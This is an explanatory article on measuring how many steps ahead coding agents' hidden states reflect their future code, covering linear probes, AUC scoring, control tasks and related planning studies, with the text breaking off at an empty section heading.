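# Latent Programming Horizons: How Far Ahead Coding Agents Plan and How It Is Measured

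## Coding agents, hidden states and probes

A coding agent is a language model in a loop that lets it read files, edit code and run commands until it submits a solution. One attempt at a task often takes dozens of steps. Because the model writes its text one small piece at a time, it could in principle work without looking ahead, reacting to each result as it arrives. The latent programming horizon measures how many steps ahead the model's internal state reflects the agent's future code, for example whether its state at step 10 already reflects the code at step 30. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, tested two openly available models and found a signal above chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

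### One bug fix, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed task for an agent. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns a string into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the line `hit = kern in s` used the variable `kern` before it had a value.

The following run is invented, but the bug is real. The agent starts by searching the code for the name `kernS`. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, executes the search and appends the matching lines to the model's text. The agent opens the file, writes a few sentences about which path through the function skips the assignment, and runs the failing input to reproduce the crash. At step 10 it edits the code so that `kern` starts out as an empty string. This stops the crash, but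 when the agent tries other inputs at step 12, one that used to work gives a wrong answer. The agent reads more code and, at step 19, replaces its first change with a better one, which moves the offending line to a place where `kern` always has a value. Its checks pass, and it submits the fix at step 23.

A step is one response by the agent, together with its tool call and the output that comes back. An edit is a change to the codebase that such a call makes, and a run is the complete attempt, so this run has 23 steps and two edits. Silva and colleagues write a run as one long string of text:

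$$C_1 \oplus A_1 \oplus O_1 \oplus A_2 \oplus O_2 \oplus \dots \oplus A_S \oplus O_S$$

Here $C_1$ is the opening instructions, $A_s$ is the agent's response at step $s$, $O_s$ is the tool's output, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces end to end. When the model begins its tenth response, it has access to everything before $A_{10}$, and the rest of the sequence does not exist yet. In the 22,714 runs that Silva and colleagues collected, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so for most of a typical run the code does not change while the agent reads, thinks and tests.

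The tasks came from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories, which professional developers screened for clear wording and fair tests. The agent gets the bug report and the code but not the tests that grade it, and its edits must make the tests for the bug pass without breaking tests that passed before. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder successor of the same name, with 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Some of the problems would take a professional hours or days. Silva and colleagues used the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which include languages other than Python.

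Both benchmarks contain flawed tasks that fail some correct programs and pass some incomplete ones, which adds noise to any study that treats test results as ground truth. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's models did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of Pro tasks are broken.

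Memorisation is a more difficult problem for a study of foresight, because a model that has memorised a fix might carry traces of it from the first step, and those traces would look much like a plan. OpenAI also found that frontier models from three companies could reproduce the reference fix for some Verified tasks, evidently because it was in their training data. OpenAI did not test the two models that Silva and colleagues studied, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

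### What a hidden state is

A language model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code. The median run in the Silva dataset contains about 36,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector, computed from the vector itself and the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

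The hidden state, written $h_t^\ell$, is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds to a running total rather than replacing it. Both models in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, have hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

Information flows only forwards through the text, so anything a hidden state at step 10 holds about step 30 must be copied or inferred from the text so far, with the help of what the model learned in training. Chance also limits what the state can hold about later steps. Silva and colleagues ran their models at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, where the model draws each token at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities. Two runs can have the same text and hidden states at step 10 and still end with different programs, so even an agent with a complete plan would not be perfectly predictable.

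### Reading a property with a linear probe

Nobody can look at 2,048 numbers and see whether the code passes its tests. A probe is a small classifier that learns to do so from examples, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The researchers save many hidden states, attach to each one a label (1 if the program passes its tests, 0 if it does not), and fit the classifier to the pairs. Silva and colleagues used logistic regression, the standard linear probe:

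$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ contains one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The formula then adds a constant $b$, and the outer function converts the total into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1.

For example, if a toy hidden state is $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and training has produced the weights $w = (0.8, 0.3, -1)$ and the constant $b = -0.2$, the weighted sum is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$. Adding the constant gives 0.6, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.65 that the program passes. Another hidden state, $(0.5, 1, 2)$, gives a total of $-1.5$ and a probability of about 0.18. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until states with label 1 tend to get high probabilities and states with label 0 tend to get low ones.

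The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a "cat direction", which researchers find by averaging a model's activity over texts about cats. It also notes that the direction is only as good as the examples used to find it, and that a model may represent one concept along several directions. A probe trained on coding tasks could learn some quirk of those tasks. Silva and colleagues partly guard against this by splitting their data so that no task appears in both the training set and the test set, though different tasks from the same repository can still appear in both.

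### Scoring the probe

The usual measure for a probe of this kind is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.81, 0.65 and 0.40 to three hidden states from programs that pass their tests, and 0.55 and 0.18 to two from programs that fail. Pairing every pass with every fail gives six pairs. The passing state scores higher in every pair except 0.40 and 0.55, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

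An AUC of 1 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading here because more than 92% of the labels for whether a program parses in the Verified runs are positive. A classifier that always answered "yes" would be right more than 92% of the time without distinguishing programs that parse from those that don't. Its AUC would be exactly 0.5, since every positive-negative pair would be tied and a tie counts as half.

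The AUC can also mislead, because it measures only ranking and can compare a pass from one task with a failure from another. A probe that had learned only to tell easy bugs from hard ones would rank most passes above most failures and get a respectable score.

### What the controls rule out

With 2,048 weights, a probe might find patterns in pure noise, so Silva and colleagues retrained every probe on randomly shuffled labels. The AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.51, so the probe's flexibility does not explain the real scores. This check is necessary but fairly easy to pass, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including task difficulty and the age of the run. The control therefore shows that the hidden states contain something that correlates with passing the tests, but doesn't identify it.

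Silva and colleagues cite an older and stricter idea to support their check. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They invented a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

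A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy was therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, since it could learn random tags almost as well. This is a good reason to use linear probes, as Silva and colleagues did.

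The shuffled labels, however, are a different test from Hewitt and Liang's control. In that control, the random labels stay attached to something recognisable, and a probe can score well on new sentences by recognising it. Fully shuffled labels leave nothing to recognise, so almost any probe would score near 0.5 on new tasks. A closer counterpart for coding agents would give each repository a random label and measure how well a probe predicts it on unseen tasks from the same repositories. This would show how much of a score could come from recognising the project.

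*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises control tasks. It objects that they assign a single tag to a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible model for a control task only memorises tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation, which penalises a probe that has to memorise.

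Controls of this kind can't show whether the model uses the information. Suppose the agent has just read a log that reports three failing tests. Its hidden state will probably reflect that fact, and a probe will detect it, whether or not the next edit depends on it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show what the hidden states represent, but not whether the agent acts on it. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state during a run and see whether the code changes as predicted.

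### Three meanings of "horizon"

The best-known horizon in AI measures task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to a model's success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' skills relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

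Any figure in hours deserves some caution. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The figure also describes what a model can finish rather than how far ahead it plans. An agent might complete a day's work by responding sensibly to one test result after another, with very little in its hidden states about the code to come.

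"Horizon" can also mean the length of a written plan. Many agents list their intended actions before they start, and anyone can count the items. A five-item plan may cover fifty steps, or the agent may drop it after three.

The latent programming horizon describes only hidden states and is measured in steps. For each lookahead $k$, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict, from the hidden state at one step, a property of the program $k$ steps later. In the SymPy run, a probe that reads step 10 with a lookahead of 5 must predict that property for the program at step 15, which still contains the faulty first fix. The probe with a lookahead of 9 must predict it for the program at step 19, which works. The horizon is the largest lookahead at which predictions still beat chance, even if only by a small margin above 0.5. A step may be a one-line search or the rewrite of a whole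 file, so 25 steps don't correspond to a fixed number of hours or lines of code.

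## How far ahead a model looks within a single answer

A typical step in the Silva dataset covers roughly 700 tokens, including the tool's output. Foresight can also exist at a much smaller scale, within a single answer. As a model writes, its hidden state at one token may already contain information about later tokens or about what the finished code will do. At this scale, the lookahead $k$ counts tokens or single operations in a program.

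A model looks ahead when its hidden state predicts tokens beyond the next one better than a sensible guess from the present would. The next token is excluded because the hidden state is used to produce it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) traces this line of work to Pal and colleagues, whose linear probe could predict a model's likely output four tokens ahead, though only from some layers. The signal fades quickly in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes predicting eight tokens ahead in such text do no better than a guess based on word frequency.

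### A robot on a grid

Programs are useful for studying foresight because running them shows exactly what each line does. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small transformer (350 million parameters) from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It had no loops or conditionals, so each operation led to exactly one new state of the grid.

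Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of input and output grids, followed by a program of six to ten operations that turned each input into its output. The model never received the grids produced between operations. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs were correct.

Jin and Rinard then ran the programs the model wrote and recorded three facts after every operation: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes, some linear and others small neural networks, to predict these facts from the model's hidden state, averaged over all layers. In their results, the "current" state is the one that follows the operation the model is about to write, so predictions one and two states ahead concern operations beyond the next token. The scores are percentages that combine accuracy on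 the three facts.

| Predictor | Current state | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeat the current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The last row is a baseline that is given the robot's current position and always predicts that nothing will change. This is often correct, because putting down a marker changes none of the three facts and turning leaves the robot on the same square. The baseline therefore scores 83.9 one operation ahead without any information about the future.

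Hidden states that encoded only the present could also produce the two-layer network's score of 79.2, because the present resembles the near future. The baseline row is therefore needed to judge whether a score shows foresight. Only one of the six scores for future states beats the baseline. That is the two-layer network's score two operations ahead, which is 1.7 points higher. The same check matters even more for coding agents, because the code in a typical run stays the same for many steps at a time.

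The comparison also slightly favors the baseline, which receives the true current state. The best probe has to infer that state from the hidden state, and it does so with only 82.3% accuracy. If a probe with that accuracy always predicted no change, and its errors were unrelated to the robot's movements, it would score about 0.823 × 0.839, or 69%, one operation ahead and 62% two ahead, plus a few points for errors that happened to match the later state. The real probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%. Jin and Rinard make a similar point, noting that the baseline loses accuracy much faster than the probe. The model probably looks ahead more than the 1.7-point margin suggests.

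However, some of it may come from text the model has already read. The "after" grids in the prompt show the robot's final position, so near the end of a program the "future" state is already in the prompt. Neither the baseline nor the rough calculation above accounts for this.

Another concern is that the hidden state might hold only a list of the operations so far, and the probe itself might learn to trace the robot's path from that list. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the hidden states and changing what the operations mean. In one version "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and in another every operation took on a different meaning. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the robot's new states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of operations, the new probes should have done as well as the old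 ones.

They did worse, with the two-layer network's score two operations ahead falling from 77.3 to 75.6 when left and right were swapped, and to 65.6 when every operation changed. The larger drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five operations in that version turn the robot, compared with two in the original, and a robot that turns more often is harder to follow. Swapping left and right is the cleaner comparison, and its small but statistically significant effect supports the view that the model represents some of the robot's real situation.

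### How much is left to write

Code editors often ask a model to fill a gap in existing code. The model sees the code on both sides of the gap and has to stop where the existing code resumes. *Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the code after the gap begins with `Recognizer()`, so the model's text must end with `speech.` to complete the call. The model instead wrote the full call `speech.Recognizer()` too early and then added another line that also belonged in the gap, which left the existing `Recognizer()` without `speech.` before it. The model could evidently write the call, but it put the lines in an order that could not connect to the code after the gap.

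Ding and colleagues asked whether hidden states reflect how much of the middle remains. If the middle has $M$ tokens and the model has written $t$ of them, the quantity to predict is

$$y_t = \frac{M - t}{M}$$

After two tokens of a five-token middle, for example, $y_t$ is 0.6. The researchers fitted linear probes to hidden states from 7.8 million tokens and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y_t$ that the predictions account for. $R^2$ is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

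They compared two versions of each of four code models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Both versions went through the same amount of further training on code, but one also had to estimate $y_t$ at every token of the middle. On new code, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.36 to 0.52 for the models without this extra task and 0.91 to 0.93 for the models with it.

Scores of 0.36 to 0.52 are well above zero, so Ding and colleagues go too far in concluding that ordinary training gives a model no awareness of how much it has left to write. But these low scores don't establish foresight either. A hidden state that encoded only the number of tokens written so far would help a probe, because a model that has written more tokens usually has less of the middle left to write. A fair baseline would predict $y_t$ from that number alone, but the study doesn't include one.

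*LARFT* (2026), a later study of how models follow length instructions, avoids this problem by probing at the first generated token, when there is nothing to count yet. It found a signal there for the length of the whole response, mainly in deeper layers.

The extra training also improved the code. On SAFIM, a benchmark of gap-filling in four programming languages, the average share of correct answers rose by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Training the smallest model to predict the next four tokens at once lowered its score from 47.7% to 46.7%. Ding and colleagues argue that four tokens are too few, because the join with the existing code may be much further away.

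*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to look ahead. The model feeds its hidden states back into itself for several rounds before it outputs a token, and those states are trained to match the tokens that come next. Accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles rose from 78.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy on mazes rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

### Chains of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that reasoning is present in the hidden states before the model writes it.

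Xu and colleagues' probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The small network also receives a number from 1 to 8 for how many tokens ahead to predict. Versions of the probe predict the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues applied the probes to twelve kinds of task and two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning. They treat the second model's foresight as an upper bound because that model reasons more briefly and directly.

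A prediction for an individual token counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. This is lenient, but reasonable for a model that picks its tokens partly at random. With the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined over the rest of the eight-token range, most clearly on questions about facts and meaning. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy declined similarly but started much lower.

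The exceptions were two tasks, Parity and Cycle, where the specially trained model's hidden states predicted tokens further ahead. In Parity, the model determines whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it determines from a shuffled list of links whether a path connects two points. But its reasoning on these tasks is very regular. A line in a Cycle answer gives a line number, the previous line's endpoint, an arrow and the next point. Much of the text follows from this format, so a probe can predict it several tokens ahead even if the hidden states don't encode where the path leads.

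On Parity, the final answer also became predictable only at the end. Xu and colleagues probed the specially trained model just after it had counted each of the last four digits. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the first three of these, no better than chance, and 0.97 after the last. They call the horizon "myopic" because of results like this. In their view, the hidden states mostly support the next small step in the reasoning, and the model has no precise plan for the whole.

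On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often pick up a hint of the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues regard this as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan, because the early predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers when it had to respond without reasoning. The hint can still help decide when to skip reasoning. When they let Qwen3-32B do so wherever the early prediction was confident, it skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems. Its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

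Predictions of total length were unreliable on most tasks. The apparent success on Parity could reflect the length of the digit sequence in the prompt, since longer sequences take longer to count. Predictions were poor on Cycle, where total length depends on how far apart two points are, which isn't obvious from the prompt. Any probe for length could pick up similar cues from the prompt, including one that reads the first generated token.

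The evidence for a short horizon is stronger for exact tokens than for plans in a broader sense, because a model can have a plan without knowing its outcome. Someone who sets out to count the 2s in a row of 41 digits knows the procedure in advance, but not whether the total will be odd. Qwen3-32B gets 46.8% on Parity when it has to answer immediately, so it apparently can't work out the result without counting. A probe for the answer would not detect the plan to count.

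Less exact targets can also remain predictable for longer. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at the break between two paragraphs. These states often revealed the topic of the next paragraph, but the amount of information was comparable to a lookahead of only five to ten tokens. The model seemed to form or revise its outline of the next paragraph at the break rather than earlier. The 25 steps that Silva and colleagues report for coding agents are compatible with a horizon of a few tokens, because their probes predict which of two outcomes will occur, such as passing or failing the tests, rather than a particular word.

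### Measuring foresight without a probe

All these studies train a probe to predict the future, so part of any score may reflect what the probe has learned. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used mutual information instead. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

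Here $p(a,b)$ is how often the values $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each occurs overall. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both fair coin tosses. If they always match, you can work out one from the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.19 bits if they match three times out of four, and to 0 if they are unrelated.

The formula requires counting how often values occur together, which is impossible with raw hidden states. In one of the tasks, the states for a single prompt contain almost 600,000 numbers, and no two prompts produce the same ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to compress all of a prompt's hidden states, except those of the last layer, into one of 256 codes. A similar network compresses the last-layer state that produces each token into one of 64 codes. The researchers could then count how often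 each pair of codes occurred and calculate how much the prompt's hidden states have in common with the state at a later token.

The compressing networks learn only to reconstruct hidden states from the codes. Their training doesn't use later tokens, so they can't learn to predict them as a probe can. They still discard a lot of information, and what they keep affects the result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore treat the values as relative, dividing each one by the largest in the same experiment and comparing only the trends.

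The experiments used models about the size of GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar in which each word depends mostly on its neighbours. The mutual information was highest for the first generated token and dropped to about a fifth of that ten tokens later.

The second task was to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the links in random order, and the model has to get from point 1 to point 2, for example by writing "1 9 5 2". The information did not fade as it did in the first task. On short paths, the model's processing of the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, although the model writes the first one earlier. The model probably works backwards from the goal, since the last stop before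 point 2 is easy to find because it must link directly to point 2.

The horizon therefore depends on what the task demands. A model can do well on the grammar by attending to the last few words, but in the path-finding task it needs some idea of what follows the first move, because some of the routes out of point 1 lead nowhere. Networks that play games show a similar pattern. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes work by Jenner and colleagues, who found good moves up to three turns ahead in the internal states of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program.

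Mutual information doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. Some of the shared information could arise because both states depend on the prompt, which contains all the links and which the model rereads whenever it writes a new point.

Another of the team's experiments makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Each prompt contained two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. On short paths, the model's work on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not take as with a decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a correct route 60% of the time. The prompt also lists the decoys' links, so having read the links doesn't by itself explain why the correct route stands out from the decoys.

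### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even a genuine signal about the future can have two different causes, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with later tokens that is no use for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

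A probe can't tell the two apart, because the information is there in both cases. Wu and colleagues looked at how training produces it. During training, the model's error at each token leads to small adjustments in its weights. The total adjustment follows the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error in the prediction made at token $j$, and $\nabla_{\theta_i}$ indicates how a change to the computation at token $i$ would affect it. The terms with $j = i$ improve each prediction for its own sake. The terms with $j > i$ reward the computation at one token for making later predictions better, and these are what can teach a model to pre-cache.

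Wu and colleagues trained some models without the second kind of term, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but training never rewards it for computing something because later tokens will need it. The myopia gap is the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance. If it is large, the ordinary model's advantage must come from pre-caching.

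They first built a task that is very hard without preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x$ and a random bit. It must repeat $x$ unless the bit is 1, in which case it must add up $\sin(10x)$ for the ten previous numbers. That sum is too much for a two-layer network to compute all at once, but it is easy if the network computed each sine when the number came in, even though the sine didn't help with the output at that position. The ordinary model learned to do this, even when the bit was 1 only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines would never be needed. When the bit was 1 in 30% of cases, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

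Linear probes detected $\sin(10x)$ in the hidden state at the position where the model received $x$. A linear probe can't compute a sine from $x$, so the model must have computed it.

Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on 64-token passages. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model with no access to earlier tokens 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, although its training did not reward preparing for later ones, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit at this model size.

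However, the gap grew with scale. Among the Pythia models that Wu and colleagues tested, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models lost more from myopic training. They conclude that pre-caching becomes significant as models grow. Because they started from finished Pythia models and trained them further, the comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2, and their 64-token passages leave little room for long-range preparation. Both models in the Silva study are much more recent, and at least one is far larger, with 35 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to how much they pre-cache.

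None of the other studies used myopic training, so their results can only suggest one reading or the other. The rapid decline that Xu and colleagues found over eight tokens and the decline in the invented grammar both fit breadcrumbs, because information that helps predict the next word tends to help a little with nearby words. Jin and Rinard's result is compatible with both readings. A model that represents roughly where the robot has to end up can use this to choose the current operation, and the same information would reveal the robot's state two operations later.

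Ordinary training gave Ding and colleagues' models at most a weak ability to estimate how much was left to write. The extra task then trained them to make this estimate at every token, so finding it in their hidden states is not evidence that models prepare for future tokens without such training.

Under Wu and colleagues' definition, even the path-finding result could be breadcrumbs, though it looks most like pre-caching because the model's work on the prompt reveals points that it will write only later. To choose a safe first move, the model has to find at least part of the route beyond it, so the later points are useful immediately. Most people would call that planning, so a small myopia gap would show only that a model does little work whose sole benefit comes later, not that it never plans.

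## What the hidden state says about the current code

At a lookahead of 0, the probe reads a hidden state from some point in a run and must determine a property of the program at that same point. This case also matters for the horizon, because a hidden state that holds nothing about the current code is unlikely to hold much about later versions.

Silva and colleagues look for a latent program representation, which they define as whatever the residual stream encodes about a program, independently of the text the agent has written or will write. The independence requirement is hard to satisfy because a hidden state also reflects whatever the agent has just read, including test results. They acknowledge that the hidden state mixes information about the program with information about the task and the conversation, and they rely on the probe to separate them. But training pushes a probe to use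 any information that predicts the label, whatever its source.

### The runs and their labels

Both models worked inside mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness, with a limit of 100 steps per run. Silva and colleagues aimed for ten runs by each model on each of the 1,231 tasks, or 24,620 runs in total, and collected 22,714. The overall medians were 52 steps and two edits per run, but medians differed by model and benchmark. Qwen's on SWE-bench Verified were 39 steps and one edit, while Laguna's on SWE-bench Pro were 56 steps and four edits.

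The researchers saved the hidden state at every fifth token the agent wrote, excluding tool output, which produced 22.4 million vectors. They probed five of the 40 layers (1, 11, 21, 31 and 40). They trained a separate probe for each combination of property, layer, model and benchmark, or 80 probes at lookahead 0, and scored each one on tasks it had not been trained on.

Silva and colleagues recorded a new version of the program whenever a tool call changed the codebase. They tried to parse or compile each version and ran the benchmark's tests on it. They then applied the resulting labels to every token from that edit up to the next one. They treated the original code as an edit made before the run started, so the tokens before the agent's first edit also have labels.

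The SymPy run from earlier, with edits at steps 10 and 19, shows how this works. Suppose that three of the grading tests fail at the start, and that the first edit fixes two of them but breaks a test that used to pass, so two tests now fail. The second edit fixes both.

| Property | The label is 1 if | Steps 1–9 | Steps 10–18 | Steps 19–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
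| Full correctness | it passes the benchmark's tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial correctness | fewer tests fail than at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression | a test that passed at the start now fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labels change when the agent makes the edit, whether or not it knows what the edit did. In this run, the agent discovers its mistake at step 12, but the regression label is already 1 at step 10.

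The 22.4 million vectors also provide much less evidence than 22.4 million independent examples would, because all the vectors between two edits share the same labels and the dataset has only 79,480 edits.

### Results at lookahead 0

The table gives the AUC of the best layer for each probe, with the AUC of layer 1 in brackets.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
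|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.73) |
| Full correctness | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.66) |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.65) | 0.72 (0.66) | 0.84 (0.74) |
| Regression | 0.68 (0.55) | 0.72 (0.53) | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.79 (0.71) |

For the three properties that depend on tests, the scores rise from layer 1 to a peak in the middle layers and fall at the end. For example, the score of Qwen's probe for full correctness on Verified rises from 0.65 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 31, then falls to 0.75 at layer 40. Silva and colleagues suggest that the last layers lose some abstract information in favour of whatever helps to produce the next token. Qwen's probe scores about 0.10 higher than Laguna's on full correctness, but the peak is in a similar place in both models.

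"Latent Programming Horizons" also tested the probes trained on one benchmark on the other, without retraining. For full correctness, the best layer scored 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna and 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen, which is 0.05 to 0.09 lower than probes trained on the benchmark they were tested on. The probes for partial correctness transferred about as well. The probes for well-formedness fell to roughly chance in both directions.

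### Has the agent edited anything yet?

Three of the four labels are 0 until the first edit because the benchmarks start from code that fails the tests for the bug, and that code can't fail fewer tests than itself or have broken anything. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only whether the agent has edited the code, which is plain from the text of the run.

How well depends on the proportions. Suppose that 40% of the hidden states come from before the first edit, 30% from later points where the code passes, and 30% from later points where it fails. A probe that gives one score before the first edit and a higher score afterwards ranks every passing state above the first group and ties with the failing states in the last. Its AUC is

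$$\frac{40 + 0.5 \times 30}{40 + 30} \approx 0.79$$

These proportions are invented, and Silva and colleagues may have had fewer hidden states from before the first edit. But this probe can't distinguish a working fix from a broken one, and its score is still as high as many in the table.

This explanation is especially plausible for Qwen's runs on Verified, because about 57% of them contain at most one edit. In those runs, the label for full correctness changes at most once, and the probe never has to detect that a second edit improved on the first. It can do well by combining whether the edit has happened with whether Qwen usually solves the task. Computing the AUC only over hidden states after the first edit would make the first of these cues uninformative, and it would need no new data.

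### What the agent has just read

Agents run tests constantly, and the results go into the text the model reads. An agent doesn't see the tests used to grade it, but it can run the project's existing tests, which reveal many regressions. The scripts it writes to reproduce the bug usually show whether the fix works.

The obvious control is a classifier given only the text, which could use the last test result, the number of edits so far, the step number and the programming language. If it matched the probe's accuracy, we would have no reason to think the model had computed anything about the code that wasn't already in the text. Silva and colleagues did not fit this baseline; their only control was the shuffled labels.

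Layer 1 gives a very rough substitute, since the model has done little processing by then. For full correctness, the middle layers beat layer 1 by 0.14 to 0.18, so the signal doesn't come only from the word the agent is writing. But deeper layers are also better at tracking earlier text, because it takes some processing to connect the current token to a message such as "3 failed" that may be thousands of tokens back. We would therefore expect this gap whether the hidden state reflects an analysis of the code or only the last test result.

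When transferred to the other benchmark, Laguna's layer-1 probes for full correctness drop to between 0.50 and 0.53, while its middle-layer probes stay well above chance, so the middle layers must contain something more general than project names. However, both benchmarks used the same harness, so an edit or a failed test looks much the same in both, and a probe that relied on such cues would transfer too.

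An agent that remembers its last test result has useful information about its code, but whether this counts as representing the program is debatable. Someone monitoring the agent could get the same information from the log, without access to any hidden states. A better test of whether the hidden states represent the program would use only the tokens between an edit and the next test output, when the program has changed and nothing in the text reveals the result. In the SymPy run, those are the tokens at the end of step 10 and in the next step or two.

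### The odd case of the parsing probe

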